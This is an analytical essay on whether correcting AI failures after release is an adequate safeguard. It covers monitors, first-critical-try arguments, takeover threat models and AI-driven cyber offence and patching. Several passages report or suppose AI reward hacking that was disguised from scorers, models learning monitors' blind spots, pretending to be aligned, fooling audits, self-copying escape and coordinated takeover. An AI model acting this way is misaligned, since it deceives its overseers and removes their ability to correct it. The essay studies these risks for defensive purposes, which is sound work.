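Correcting a model can make its next failure harder to detect, as Kutasov and colleagues warned about training on cases that resemble tests. A developer that finds misbehaviour will normally train the model against it, and this training reduces the misbehaviour that the developer can measure. If the model can lower that measure by behaving well or by misbehaving where nobody looks, training may encourage both.

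Training a model against the failures a monitor catches can lengthen the detection lag. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 80 of those. After the developer trains against the caught cases, the monitor catches only one case in 10,000 runs, but 15 of the 20 it used to miss remain. The developer sees an 80-fold improvement, while the true rate has fallen about sixfold, from 100 to 16. That is still a real gain, but the monitor now catches one case in 16 instead of four in five, so a failure that does occur will probably go on for much longer before anybody knows.

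The Hugging Face incident offers some support for the first half of this worry. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed in training. The unpatched methods earned rewards, so the model learned to use them more. Rewarding a model whenever graders see nothing wrong selects for cheating they can't see, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI likewise warned, after pausing its long-running model, that such a model can "learn the blind spots of an approval system".

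There is less evidence for the second half, that models are already hiding their intentions from the people who monitor them. The agents in July discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, even while they tried to disguise their actions from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. As long as models keep reasoning this openly, developers can learn from failures and correct them, and METR's optimism about monitoring is justified.

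Monitors may become less reliable at catching misbehaviour if developers train models directly on what the monitors report. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI plans to train more against cheating and deception and to monitor more of its models' reasoning. Both responses are reasonable, and it would be hard to defend leaving known misbehaviour uncorrected. But if alerts later fall, the models could be misbehaving less or hiding it better, and the alerts alone won't show which. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

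A developer can use two monitors and train the model against the findings of only one. If both monitors then find fewer problems, that suggests the model has improved. A drop in only the first monitor's findings suggests that the model has learned what that monitor looks for. It is hard to keep the second monitor's findings out of training, because each serious incident it catches gives the developer a good reason to train on it.

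## Failures that allow no second attempt

After the break-in at Hugging Face, both companies were still able to respond. Deploy-then-fix depends on someone being able to respond after every failure, but its most serious critics think a failure will eventually leave no one able to do so.

The best-known argument that some AI failures allow no second attempt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they couldn't learn from this failure because no one would survive it. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable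 than any human, in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future that listed the simple methods that really work. Engineers normally find such methods by failing many times, and he doesn't expect AI developers to get enough chances.

The argument has four steps:

1. People can correct a failure after release only if they notice it and survive it.
2. Some failures of very capable systems would be neither noticed in time nor survived.
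3. Success with weaker systems does not guarantee success with the first system able to cause such a failure.
4. Correction after release therefore cannot be the safeguard against these failures.

If the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows, but it leaves open how likely such a failure is. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, compares the situation to drinking from a new bottle of water. A person gets only one try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. Someone could accept all four steps and still think the danger from AI is small, but they would need a reason other than a plan to fix the problem when it appears.

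### Noticing a failure and surviving it

Suppose an update makes a chatbot end every answer with three questions. Users complain, the developer restores the old version, and the next update has to pass a test for needless questions. Correction worked because people noticed the failure and survived it. Releasing the update may even have been the best way to find the flaw, since a few testers might not have minded the questions.

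A flaw is harder to notice if people like its effects. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard looks better while customers have as many problems as before. In time customers have more, because nobody sees the problems. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings hides faults in the same way, even if the model is weak.

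Leaded petrol shows how long a failure can stay hidden. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people's minds became clear only after decades of large-scale use. No laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed that harm. Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time without destroying humanity, and answers that humanity was hard to destroy with 20th-century technology.

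A leaked weapon recipe can be impossible to correct even if people notice the leak at once and nearly everyone survives. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans. The model would have warned that the design could easily be turned into a bomb if anyone had thought to ask. Retraining the model would not take back the plans. If the weapon were less destructive, people might still be able to limit the harm, for example by restricting an ingredient. The first step of the argument therefore has to be stricter than it sounds, requiring that people notice a failure while they can still stop the harm.

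Developers could ask another AI which questions they have forgotten to ask. Wentworth doubts this is enough, and imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder is dangerous.

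If an AI agent copies itself, people's ability to correct the failure depends on how soon they notice it. The owner can switch off every copy while they all run in one data centre, but once copies are running in many countries, people may not find them all, and any copy they miss can make more.

The system used to deliver fixes can fail too. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that engineers could update by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another. A hosted model seems much easier to update than a lander on Mars, but only while its developer controls the servers. An agent that took over those servers could stop the developer from correcting it.

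### Where fast exploitation matters

Suppose an agent's copies double every day, and people can remove them all if they finish before there are about 1,000. Starting from a single copy, the agent reaches that number in ten days. If people need three days to notice it and four to shut it down, they finish with three days to spare. Now suppose the agent exploits flaws in servers faster, and its copies double every 12 hours. It reaches 1,000 copies in five days, so the same seven-day response finishes two days too late.

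Fast exploitation leaves less time between warning and disaster. It matters mainly to the first step of the argument, because it can turn a failure that people would have noticed and survived into one they can't stop. It matters much less to the third step, which concerns whether an agent that behaved well while it was weak will behave well once it is strong. That depends on how its training generalizes, and it would be just as uncertain if every server took a month to break into.

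Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that fast progress in AI will leave no time for "slow trial and error". Fast progress also gives developers fewer generations of models to learn from before a dangerous one arrives. Yudkowsky argues that a sudden jump in ability could break many of the assumptions behind a model's alignment at once.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay describes the whole problem as one of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can steer it back. On this view, developers can protect themselves by slowing the drift or by responding faster, though a faster response doesn't help if nobody can see the drift.

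### How a failure could be final

In Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme story of such a failure, an AI gets access to the internet, designs microscopic machines, persuades an unwitting person to assemble the first of them, and kills everyone at the same moment. It gives no sign of its intentions until it is almost certain to win.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's best-known critic on this subject, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He thinks the microscopic machines scenario is very unlikely because weaker systems would come first, and these would either kill people in "more boring ways" or greatly improve the research that people could use to defend themselves. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities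 for long, since developers constantly train their systems to produce impressive results, which selects against systems that hold back.

Christiano's reply gives reason to think that an undetected leap to overwhelming power is less likely. But it supports relying on correction after release only if the earlier, more mundane failures are also survivable.

Carlsmith gives the argument a clearer threshold, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. AI systems have this advantage if they would succeed in an attempt to kill or disempower all humans.

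| Who could take power | What would have to happen | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | It tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent |
| Several agents together | They all try, and manage to coordinate | Depend less on AI to restrain other AI, and cut off the agents' ways of communicating |
| Several agents separately, within a short time | Something prompts them all, such as a war or another agent's attempt | Avoid depending on systems that could all fail together, since cutting off communication is not enough |
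| Several agents separately, over a long time | One escapes after another, and people don't regain control in between | Notice and correct each escape before the next |

Correction after release could be the main defence only in the last case. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and another escapes somewhere else six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they probably won't have if the escapes are only a few days apart. Carlsmith thinks it is possible and worthwhile to prevent any single agent from gaining such power. He is less hopeful about groups of agents, because people may need AI to defend themselves against AI. A company that uses one very capable agent to stop another from hacking it has a problem if the two cooperate.

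One commenter on Carlsmith's essay would drop the phrase "first critical try" because nobody can reliably tell in advance which try is critical. The AI might not know either. It could underestimate its chances, behave well the first time it could have won, and turn on people several versions later. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but this uncertainty makes things worse for a developer, who can't simply be more careful with the one release that matters.

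### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, calls the two sides of the threshold Before and After. An AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals until After, when it could succeed and so must never try. In supplementary material for the book, reproduced by a participant in the long online debate about this gap that followed *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Because Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

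Whether a fix carries over to new cases matters more for some failures than for others. It matters little when a chatbot asks needless questions, because a developer who has fixed this in one chatbot can fix it separately in the next. It matters more for weapon recipes, because a model that refuses every known recipe may still not recognise the danger in a new design. It matters most for an agent that could make copies of itself that nobody can recall, because an agent that never had a realistic chance to escape hasn't shown that it would turn one down.

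In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that some problems may appear only in very capable systems, or return after an early patch has suppressed them. One such problem is a model that pretends to be aligned. If this problem first appears at a typical point, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear after it. Developers would then be looking for those problems in a system that might be deceiving them.

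His example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve, built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had learned from earlier probes, tested this one on the ground and knew all the relevant physics, but they could not reproduce the whole flight on Earth. They understood their probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model.

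Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the two claims. Developers can build small models of alignment failures and experiment on them. They can also keep training a system as its abilities grow, so its alignment never has to hold through one drastic jump. They can study deception in advance by provoking it in systems too weak to do much harm. If they solve deception in those systems, they can trust what they see when they look for the remaining problems.

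This reply holds only if deception in weak systems resembles deception in strong ones and developers do the work without being forced to. Christiano is not confident that they will. He expects that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the pressure that failing products usually create may come too late.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that Christiano is answering a claim Yudkowsky never made. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says the question is whether developers will learn enough before the critical try, not whether they will learn anything. Another objects that the essay gives no way to determine how much is enough. Both are right. The Mars Observer shows that serious people can prepare well and still fail, but it gives no way to estimate how often AI developers would. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's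 staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but its author still considers alignment hard and unsolved.

### Small failures as warnings

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that there will be one decisive test. He expects models to take on longer and more important work step by step, from an intern's tasks to those of someone who manages whole teams. A model with secret goals would have to hide them perfectly at every step while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak also thinks it unlikely that one generation of models would avoid notice so that another, several generations later, could take power. He therefore expects increasingly large failures well before any that could end humanity, and thinks that if the worst happened, it would be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

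This makes correction sufficient only if models become more capable in small enough steps and bad tendencies show before they become dangerous. People also have to respond to the failures they see, and Barak accepts that they might explain them away.

His critics reply that reaching the threshold gradually doesn't remove it. Developers can improve their monitoring after every small failure, but they won't know whether it catches an AI that is able to take over until one exists. Another participant in the debate answers that different conditions don't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

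Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 5% chance of a serious alignment failure that earlier fixes did not prevent. Developers can repair survivable failures, but the first generation able to disempower humanity still has a 5% chance of failing, however many repairs came before it. If nine equally dangerous generations follow and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is about 40%. Small failures help by teaching developers how to lower the 5%. Barak expects these lessons to lower it a great deal, while Yudkowsky expects the reduction to be far too small.

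More time would presumably help. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, estimates that a takeover would be about three times less likely if developers had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before anything clearly superhuman arrived. This is only one person's judgement, but Lawfare's review of the 2025 book also lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would win.

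Routine repair can also make warnings less effective. According to *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, a warning will often look like a bug that is easy to patch. When Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney threatened users, many people found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. After enough patches, nobody thought of the episode as a warning. People could also stop seeing the incidents of 2026 as warnings if each ends with a repaired sandbox and a new test. A developer that is good at fixing small failures might therefore see less reason to ask what those failures have in common.

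Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a clearer signal later. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that any disaster people survive will probably come from a much weaker AI, so people will always be able to say it has little to do with superintelligence.

### Many chances to catch a misaligned model

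Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks developers can manage without a reliable theory of alignment. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he proposes accepting that training will sometimes go wrong and setting up many separate ways to notice when it does.

A developer first trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers do now. At several points it audits the model, for instance by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke it into bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, staff look for the cause, go back to a point before the problem arose and train the model again. They repeat this until they see no more warning signs, and if they fail consistently, they need a different plan. Once the signs are gone, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If a new sign appears, they look for the cause again. Anthropic followed a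 small part of this process with Claude 3.7. It found in tests during training that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

No single check has to be reliable. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of dangerously misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, fewer than one such model in a thousand will get past all six. But if one in 20 is good enough at recognising tests to fool all six, at least 5% will get past. Bowman asks only that the checks be largely independent, and wants researchers to test this by building misaligned models designed to get past all of them. If one gets through, the checks need improving, but catching them all is weaker evidence that the checks work, because there are many kinds of misaligned model that nobody has tried to build.

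A model that passes good checks may still be misaligned, especially if training rarely produces an aligned one. Suppose only one attempt in ten yields an aligned model, every aligned model passes, and 5% of misaligned ones pass too. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones would pass. A developer that kept trying until a model passed would end up with a misaligned one almost a third of the time. If half of all attempts produced an aligned model, the figure would be about 5%. Repeated retraining can also weaken the checks, just as it can weaken a monitor. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

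The proposal needs at least one known method to detect serious misalignment before it does unrecoverable harm. Bowman thinks such a method is likely to be available for systems about as capable as human experts, since in early 2025 there were essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. He expects the proposal to start failing for systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, but hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AI systems that can do research and help them find a better approach.

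Bowman and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about the strongest systems than about how far developers can safely get before reaching them. Most of the checks in Bowman's proposal come before release, and he treats monitoring afterwards as a secondary defence, so correction after release is still not the main safeguard. Monitoring would catch an agent that starts copying itself only if it covered the place where the agent first ran, which might be the developer's own laboratory.

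### The cost of delaying release

If developers can't count on fixing the worst failures after release, they could hold a model back until they are sure of it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post, argues that such a delay can increase the danger unless developers also slow down their own work. Its author shares Yudkowsky's fear of an AI takeover.

The argument concerns AI used to build better AI. A company lets its staff use a new model for research before any public release. The model helps build a stronger successor, which helps build another. If the first model is misaligned, it may pass its goals on to its successors. By the time anybody decides whether to release the last one, it may be able to fool the tests, influence the decision or escape. A rule that applies only at public release therefore comes too late. The author worries that this is true of California's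 SB 53, which requires developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model.

Meanwhile, outsiders know only the older public models. They can't study the newest one or use it to build defences, and they may not realise how fast the company is moving. Power also becomes concentrated among the few people with access. When the company releases a model, society faces one large jump instead of several small ones. Anthropic had been using the first version of Claude Mythos internally since 24 February 2026, and the author complained that it was still not public four months later. Selected partners did have access, but the author thinks limiting access to them loses most of the benefit.

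The author concedes that holding back a model also has advantages. It probably reduces misuse in the short term, since defenders get the model before criminals do. It also keeps competitors from using the model to speed up their own research, which the author considers perhaps the strongest argument for delay. The author still leans towards release, but is "far from confident".

The case for early release is weakest for information such as a weapon recipe, which members of the public might misuse. It is much stronger for a misaligned agent that could escape from the laboratory, because withholding the public version still leaves the agent in the laboratory, where it is most dangerous. But this argument holds only if outsiders would notice something the company had missed and could make the company act on it.

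The author would prefer to delay development and internal use along with public release, which would avoid the growing gap. MIRI goes further, wanting an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. Both proposals depend on competitors stopping too. In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could do so as well.

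## How rising AI capability changes both sides of the race

The recorded exploit and repair times span years in which AI improved quickly, so some are already out of date. Better AI affects how long attackers take, how many flaws they bother to attack, how long repairs take and how many flaws need repair, and some of these changes help defenders.

### What attackers gain

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete without help, measured by how long a human expert would take, and explains its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.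 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. Other estimates are similar. METR's data on general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, and *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, from The Decoder, reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking.

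The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. Its weak point is that only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limits of the newest models' abilities. Because the test limits tokens, it also understates what an attacker could get from a model by paying for more computing.

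AISI has since built harder tests. One, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

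This doesn't prove that the public model can break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a misconfiguration gave the models a head start inside it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking, because that model had the same advantages.

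As models become able to complete longer tasks, attackers can leave more of the work to them, so a flaw that once needed a rare expert can attract ordinary criminals. But the attacker still has to notice the flaw and decide to use it. In the PaperCut case, better models could have shortened the agents' four hours of work, but not the four days the attacker waited before starting them. The doubling time for task length therefore isn't enough to predict when the time to exploit will reach any particular value.

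### Cheaper attacks and open models

Falling costs may matter as much as speed. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate that the price per token for a given level of performance might be falling anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another.

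When attacks are cheaper, more flaws become worth attacking. In the earlier example, exploitation takes five days on average and repair takes one. If one flaw in a hundred draws attackers, the chance that they exploit at least one of ten flaws before it is repaired is under 2%. If one in ten does, the chance is about 15%, even if nobody works any faster. There is no sign yet that the share of flaws attacked is rising, since attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% in 2026.

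Developers keep the strongest models behind safeguards, so attackers also benefit when open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28.

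Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest estimate, which puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch's tests differ from AISI's, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed, and a criminal who can retry cheaply may need only one success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a Chinese model shortly before its planned open release. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so 20 times on average. But it completed an attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By then, the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

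### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, often with better access. A software maker has its own source code and can search a new version for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders stronger or less restricted models than the public gets.

Some large companies are already fixing more flaws as a result. Anthropic reports that Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Project Glasswing, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

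AI can both find flaws and draft repairs. OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases in about three months, according to CyberMaterial. Human reviewers marked about 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and AI systems classified more than 500,000 as resolved. The second number is harder to rely on without knowing how often the automatic classification is wrong. In its first week, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes.

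Agents can speed up testing too. They can run an exploit against the program before and after the repair, as the PaperCut attacker's agents did. Agents have also already tested training fixes for misaligned models.

It is hard to give defenders these skills without also giving them to attackers. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, its score on turning known flaws into working exploits rose from about 26% to 39.5%. An attacker can break in with the same skill a defender uses to show that a flaw is serious.

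### Where repair stalls

Anthropic's public records show what happens when finding flaws becomes much faster than fixing them. Alongside Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic itself uses Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports them to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard gives these totals for 2 November.

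| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly and that may contain false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixed flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. VulnCheck used the status of each entry in Anthropic's ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report, as Cornelißen (2026) explains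 in *Glasswing*. By VulnCheck's count, about 4% of the reported flaws are fixed, compared with about 12% by Anthropic's.

Anthropic's and VulnCheck's counts also suggest different trends. According to a message on the Openwall (2026) security site, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them (6%). If Anthropic counted patches the same way in November, the share had doubled by then. But VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes since early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidate flaws.

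Even Anthropic's count implies a long wait. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about three a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458, even with no new reports. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are recent. In September, VulnCheck counted only 2,096 flaws that were reported but not fixed, so more than half of the 4,866 in November had entered the ledger since then. Many of these newer flaws were probably still within the 90 days that Anthropic allows before it publishes a flaw. Some reports may also turn out to be mistaken.

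Anthropic did not answer Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on VulnCheck's criticism before Poireault's article came out. It had given a partial answer in October, when it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". On its dashboard, Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and the number of patches a lagging indicator, because patches take a long time to create. The review bottleneck explains why most candidates have not reached a maintainer, but not why most reported flaws remain unpatched.

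Anthropic's remedy is a scanner that maintainers can ask to have run on their projects. They don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers to check the results, but they have to do that work themselves. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45. By early November he had assessed 25 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

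VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, so it has an interest in a dramatic story. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, where the same staff can often confirm the flaw and write the patch. The criticism of Glasswing is therefore most convincing for open-source projects, which many other programs depend on and which often have few people to handle reports.

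### The days that faster engineering leaves

Suppose the booking firm takes ten days to fix a flaw. Engineers spend two of those days writing and checking the fix. The other eight are spent judging the report (one day), getting approval for a patch (one), letting a few clinics try it (two) and waiting for the others to install it (four). If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the whole process still takes 8.2 days, and even instant engineering would only reduce it to eight.

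The firm can end up worse off if AI speeds up attackers more than it speeds up correction. In the simple model of the race, if exploitation takes five days on average and correction takes ten, attackers can use each flaw for an average of 6.7 days. If AI makes the engineering instant, correction takes eight days and the average falls to 4.9. But if AI also lets attackers start after one day on average, they can use each flaw for 7.1 days, which is longer than before either side had AI. Halving the eight days of correction would then reduce the average to 3.2.

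AI can also make those eight days longer. If the firm can judge 10 reports a day and AI tools send it 12, the backlog grows by two a day. After 50 days, a new report has to wait 10 days before anyone reads it.

Judging severity is hard to automate fully because it depends on how people use the software. VulnCheck cites an analysis, also reported by Cornelißen, in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's judgement under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Maintainers know their software best, but they may prefer a rating that creates less work.

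Someone then has to decide to act and take responsibility for the disruption. A faster repair would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the staff who saw the first alert didn't think anything needed repair.

AI can run thousands of tests to check a fix for side effects, but somebody still has to know what must keep working, such as receptionists being able to see everyone's appointments.

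Coordination depends on people outside the firm. If a flaw affects many projects, they all need time to prepare before it becomes public. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to cause a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations will have to install, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Each update may arrive sooner with AI, but the same administrators have to install all of them.

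All of these steps could become faster. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* includes automated response among the ways AI could help defenders, and OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for the most serious alerts. But when organisations automate a decision, some wrong decisions will take effect before anyone checks them. That is acceptable if the result is a brief, unnecessary pause in a test, but not if it is a faulty patch that reaches every hospital at once.

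### Whether flaws can run out

Rapid repair helps much more if flaws eventually run out. In 2014 Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix makes a program noticeably safer, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one flaw can easily find another. A plan that the security researcher Dan Geer proposed the same year makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse. He wanted the US government to outbid every other buyer of vulnerabilities and publish them all so that makers could fix them.

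Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but researchers can look at how often different people find the same one. Suppose two teams search a program separately, and each finds 100 flaws. If 20 of these are the same, each team has found a fifth of what the other found, which suggests a total of about 500. If only two are the same, the total is about 5,000:

Estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws found by both

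If a firm fixes 100 flaws a year and new code adds 20, it will take about six years to eliminate 500 existing flaws and more than 60 years to eliminate 5,000. If an attacker knows of one secret flaw, there is a 20% chance that the first 100 fixes will include it when there are 500 flaws, but only a 2% chance when there are 5,000.

Studies of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered have produced quite different rates. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently at least twice within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the zero-days in a private collection in a year. They could both be right, because the first study covered popular software that many people were searching, while the owners of a private collection have reason to choose flaws that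 others are likely to miss.

The number of duplicates in the Glasswing ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. This is weak evidence that other people were finding the flaws first, although VulnCheck interpreted it that way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise may mean that Claude is starting to run out of flaws it can find in these projects, or that one flaw produced several crashes. An earlier review by VulnCheck provides better evidence of rediscovery. It describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another finder, AISLE, had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

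AI could make rediscovery more common. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used, and an unpatched flaw is less likely to stay secret. Maintainers therefore have a reason to patch faster. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90. But if a maintainer is already months behind, publishing sooner may only alert attackers to the flaw before there is a patch.

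Better tools can also find more flaws, so a program with no flaws that this year's models can find may still have some that next year's models can. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) argues that language models can find only kinds of flaw that people already know about. If so, defenders could eventually eliminate those kinds. The Zero Energy test counts against this view, because AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in earlier tests.

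Jailbreaks are even harder to count. People can word a harmful request in endless ways, so no developer can block every wording. There may be far fewer underlying strategies, such as hiding the request in a cipher, and the 2024 experiment with retrained classifiers showed that one example can be enough to block most variants. Repeated fixing should eventually make new jailbreaks very rare if there are few strategies, but if there are many, each fix will only make the next jailbreak take longer to find.

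The rise in the time experts need to find a jailbreak, from minutes to hours, doesn't show whether the supply is running out, because developers would probably remove the easiest jailbreaks first in either case. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just blocked in GPT-5.6, which suggests that the supply was not close to running out in mid-2026. A new model can also bring back the need to search for jailbreaks if old fixes don't carry over, and its greater abilities mean that a successful jailbreak gives access to more capabilities.

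A developer who expects flaws to run out can use a burst of repairs to reduce later work. If the flaws don't run out, the developer has to keep repair staff, monitoring and reporting channels in place for as long as the system is in use.

### Which side the trends favour

According to a commentary for the think tank RUSI, if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage shifts to areas where people still add something AI can't, such as niche skills or help from an insider. For now, defenders often get access to the best models first, but this lead helps only if they can finish their repairs before it ends.

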